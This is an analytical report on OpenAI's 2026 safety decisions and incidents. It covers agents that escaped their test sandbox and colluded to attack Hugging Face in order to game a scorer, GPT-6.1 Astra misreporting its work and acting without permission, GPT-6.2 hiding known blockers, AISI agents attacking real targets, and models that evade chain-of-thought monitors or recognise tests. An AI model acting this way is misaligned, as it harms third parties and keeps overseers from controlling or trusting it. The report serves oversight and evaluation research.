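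People inside OpenAI take all of these steps. The company promises to bring in outside testers only if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. It may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and believes overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The rationale is that a safeguard achieves little when anyone can get the same help elsewhere, but this rule also means one careless company can lower the standard for others.

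OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical for hacking. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards sufficient, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work to strengthen those safeguards, but it chose a bad time to decide what a Critical model needed, because it was preparing to sell one.

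OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company has also begun to write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It says the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review its judgements, so it is unclear how often they do.

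### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the housing office asked such an agent to tidy its waiting list, the agent might email forty applicants to demand missing documents and then leave the emails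 out of its report.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits, which would explain how a model could become more useful and less trustworthy in the same round of training.

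The framework sets thresholds for abilities, so it has none for these two faults. They still matter indirectly, because one way for OpenAI to justify releasing a model that is very good at hacking is to show that it follows instructions and almost never deceives anyone. If GPT-6.1 Astra could hack as well as its predecessor, the faults weakened that justification.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Jain mentioned worse results on two safety evaluations but that the report did not identify them. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but a cancelled model is never deployed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, includes sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. For the model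 that failed, the public has only an interview. A short report on each cancelled model would show how strict OpenAI's standard for release is, and it would reveal few commercial secrets because the model is not for sale.

OpenAI was probably sincere about why it shelved the model. It gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. That fits the safety explanation, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

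### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, rating it Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for improving AI. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

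This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be much milder, and OpenAI may have solved the other problem, overstepping permission, which seems more dangerous. Nobody outside the company can check, because the comparison requires the GPT-6.1 figures. The November release does show that OpenAI decides whether a model passes by an overall judgement, and that a model can pass after getting worse on something the company had recently treated as serious.

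Outside testing changed the product before this launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the filters around the model switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the safeguards would probably have blocked such requests from customers anyway, but the model's own refusals, which had nearly been lost, now provide a second layer of defence.

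### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second week of July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit known flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to be released to customers, and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

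In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The first of these agents began on the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended.

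Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and together the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their answers honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have cheated without attacking anybody. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

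The investigation produced a much fuller public record than most companies provide after an accident, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR found that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

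### Harm before release

Testing the housing office's ranking program on last year's files cannot hurt an applicant, because the program only produces a score, but an agent can act while it is being tested. Software that was still under evaluation broke into Hugging Face before anyone had used the results to decide what was safe to release. An assessment that waited for the release decision would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

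The customers' version had safeguards that were switched off for the test. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Switching safeguards off for a test also removes protection from everyone the model could reach. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before "large-scale internal deployment". Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but these agents were being tested, not deployed for employees to use. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which models could use tools.

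The federal review that began in 2026 would not have helped either, because it covers models that are nearly ready for release. News that the administration had approved GPT-5.6 came on 8 July, the day the agents began to exchange messages.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's own framework may matter to that claim. In April 2025, 15 months before the attack, the company warned in the framework that models able to get past its monitoring or its sandboxes (the sealed-off environments where it runs them) could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. The warning described the general kind of failure but did not predict that agents would cooperate to attack an outside company, so a court could reasonably find the harm foreseeable or not.

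After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It now cuts off model training from the live internet and monitors the models' reasoning and actions, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also replayed the July records through the new system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The alarm went off about half an hour after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, though OpenAI had designed the system with this incident in mind.

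A better test came on 20 September, when a different model in training found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. An alert followed within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reports. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, the staff took far too long. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

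### The British institute's accident

Independent testers also had an accident in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that some agents in a routine hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which is software anyone can inspect and contribute to. The institute knows of no real-world harm.

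As at OpenAI, some of the tasks had no apparent solution. The institute told Cyber Daily that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Its testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they thought alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the less worrying explanation that the model attacked because it thought everything was a simulation, unless it did not believe the researchers.

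### When a model recognises a test

The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. These remarks make it hard to interpret the drop in attacks, which would otherwise be good news.

Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one run in ten as a test, testers will measure an attack rate of 27%. If its successor recognises seven in ten and is otherwise identical, they will measure 9%. The successor looks three times as safe, but it will attack just as often in real use. Testers could instead compare only the runs in which the models gave no sign of recognising the test, which in this example would give 30% for both.

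That remedy works only if models write down what they notice. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It could also evade OpenAI's monitors in some tests when instructed to try. GPT-6.2 Astra evades them even better in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI was candid to publish both findings, but they make its other test results less reliable.

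Recognition can also push a result the other way, since a model that thinks its target is fake may attack more freely. This may have affected the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra before release, which Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes. The results contradict OpenAI's:

| Test, with production safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
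|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model goes after the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an unsanctioned attack through simulated open-source software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but in the institute's tests it was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to do something forbidden. Both claims may be accurate, because OpenAI built its test from the Hugging Face incident and had worked particularly on making the model respect security restrictions. The model may have learned to behave well in situations like that one without learning a general rule. In some of the institute's runs, the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

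A clean result therefore applies mainly to the models and situations tested. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage in the institute's tests of four earlier models. Three months later, the institute's staff were dealing with 19 unsanctioned actions. The number of agents also matters, because a test of one agent would not have shown what 1,200 could do together. The results of Amsterdam's pilot also contradicted its tests, but that model could not detect that it was being tested.

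More realistic tests should help, because ordinary work is harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invitation to hack something. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees' work, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, ordinary work is also less likely to provoke the rare behaviour that testers worry about most.

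### Should a company assess itself?

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's staff can examine unfinished models, read the complete reasoning behind an action and retrain a model when they find a fault. METR had to return to the company twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to get a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI's own tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before the launch, when dropping the model was still fairly easy. Independent testers can also have accidents, as the British institute did.

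OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a company on that schedule is under commercial pressure to find its results good enough. Altman has backed a call for the industry to slow down, which suggests he thinks a single company cannot easily slow down by itself. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The pauses in August and September and the cancelled model support that reply. Robinson's complaint does not show that any particular report was wrong, but outsiders depend on those reports for most of what they know, and he was in a good position to see how the company produced them.

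In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Professor Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety as well. Professor Gina Neff of Cambridge said the companies had proven that "we can't rely solely on them". The evidence from 2026 supports testing by both developers and outside testers, since OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI found the attacks that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had missed.

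METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. Its experience at OpenAI shows a weakness in relying on companies to invite investigators. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing the report. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about future invitations.
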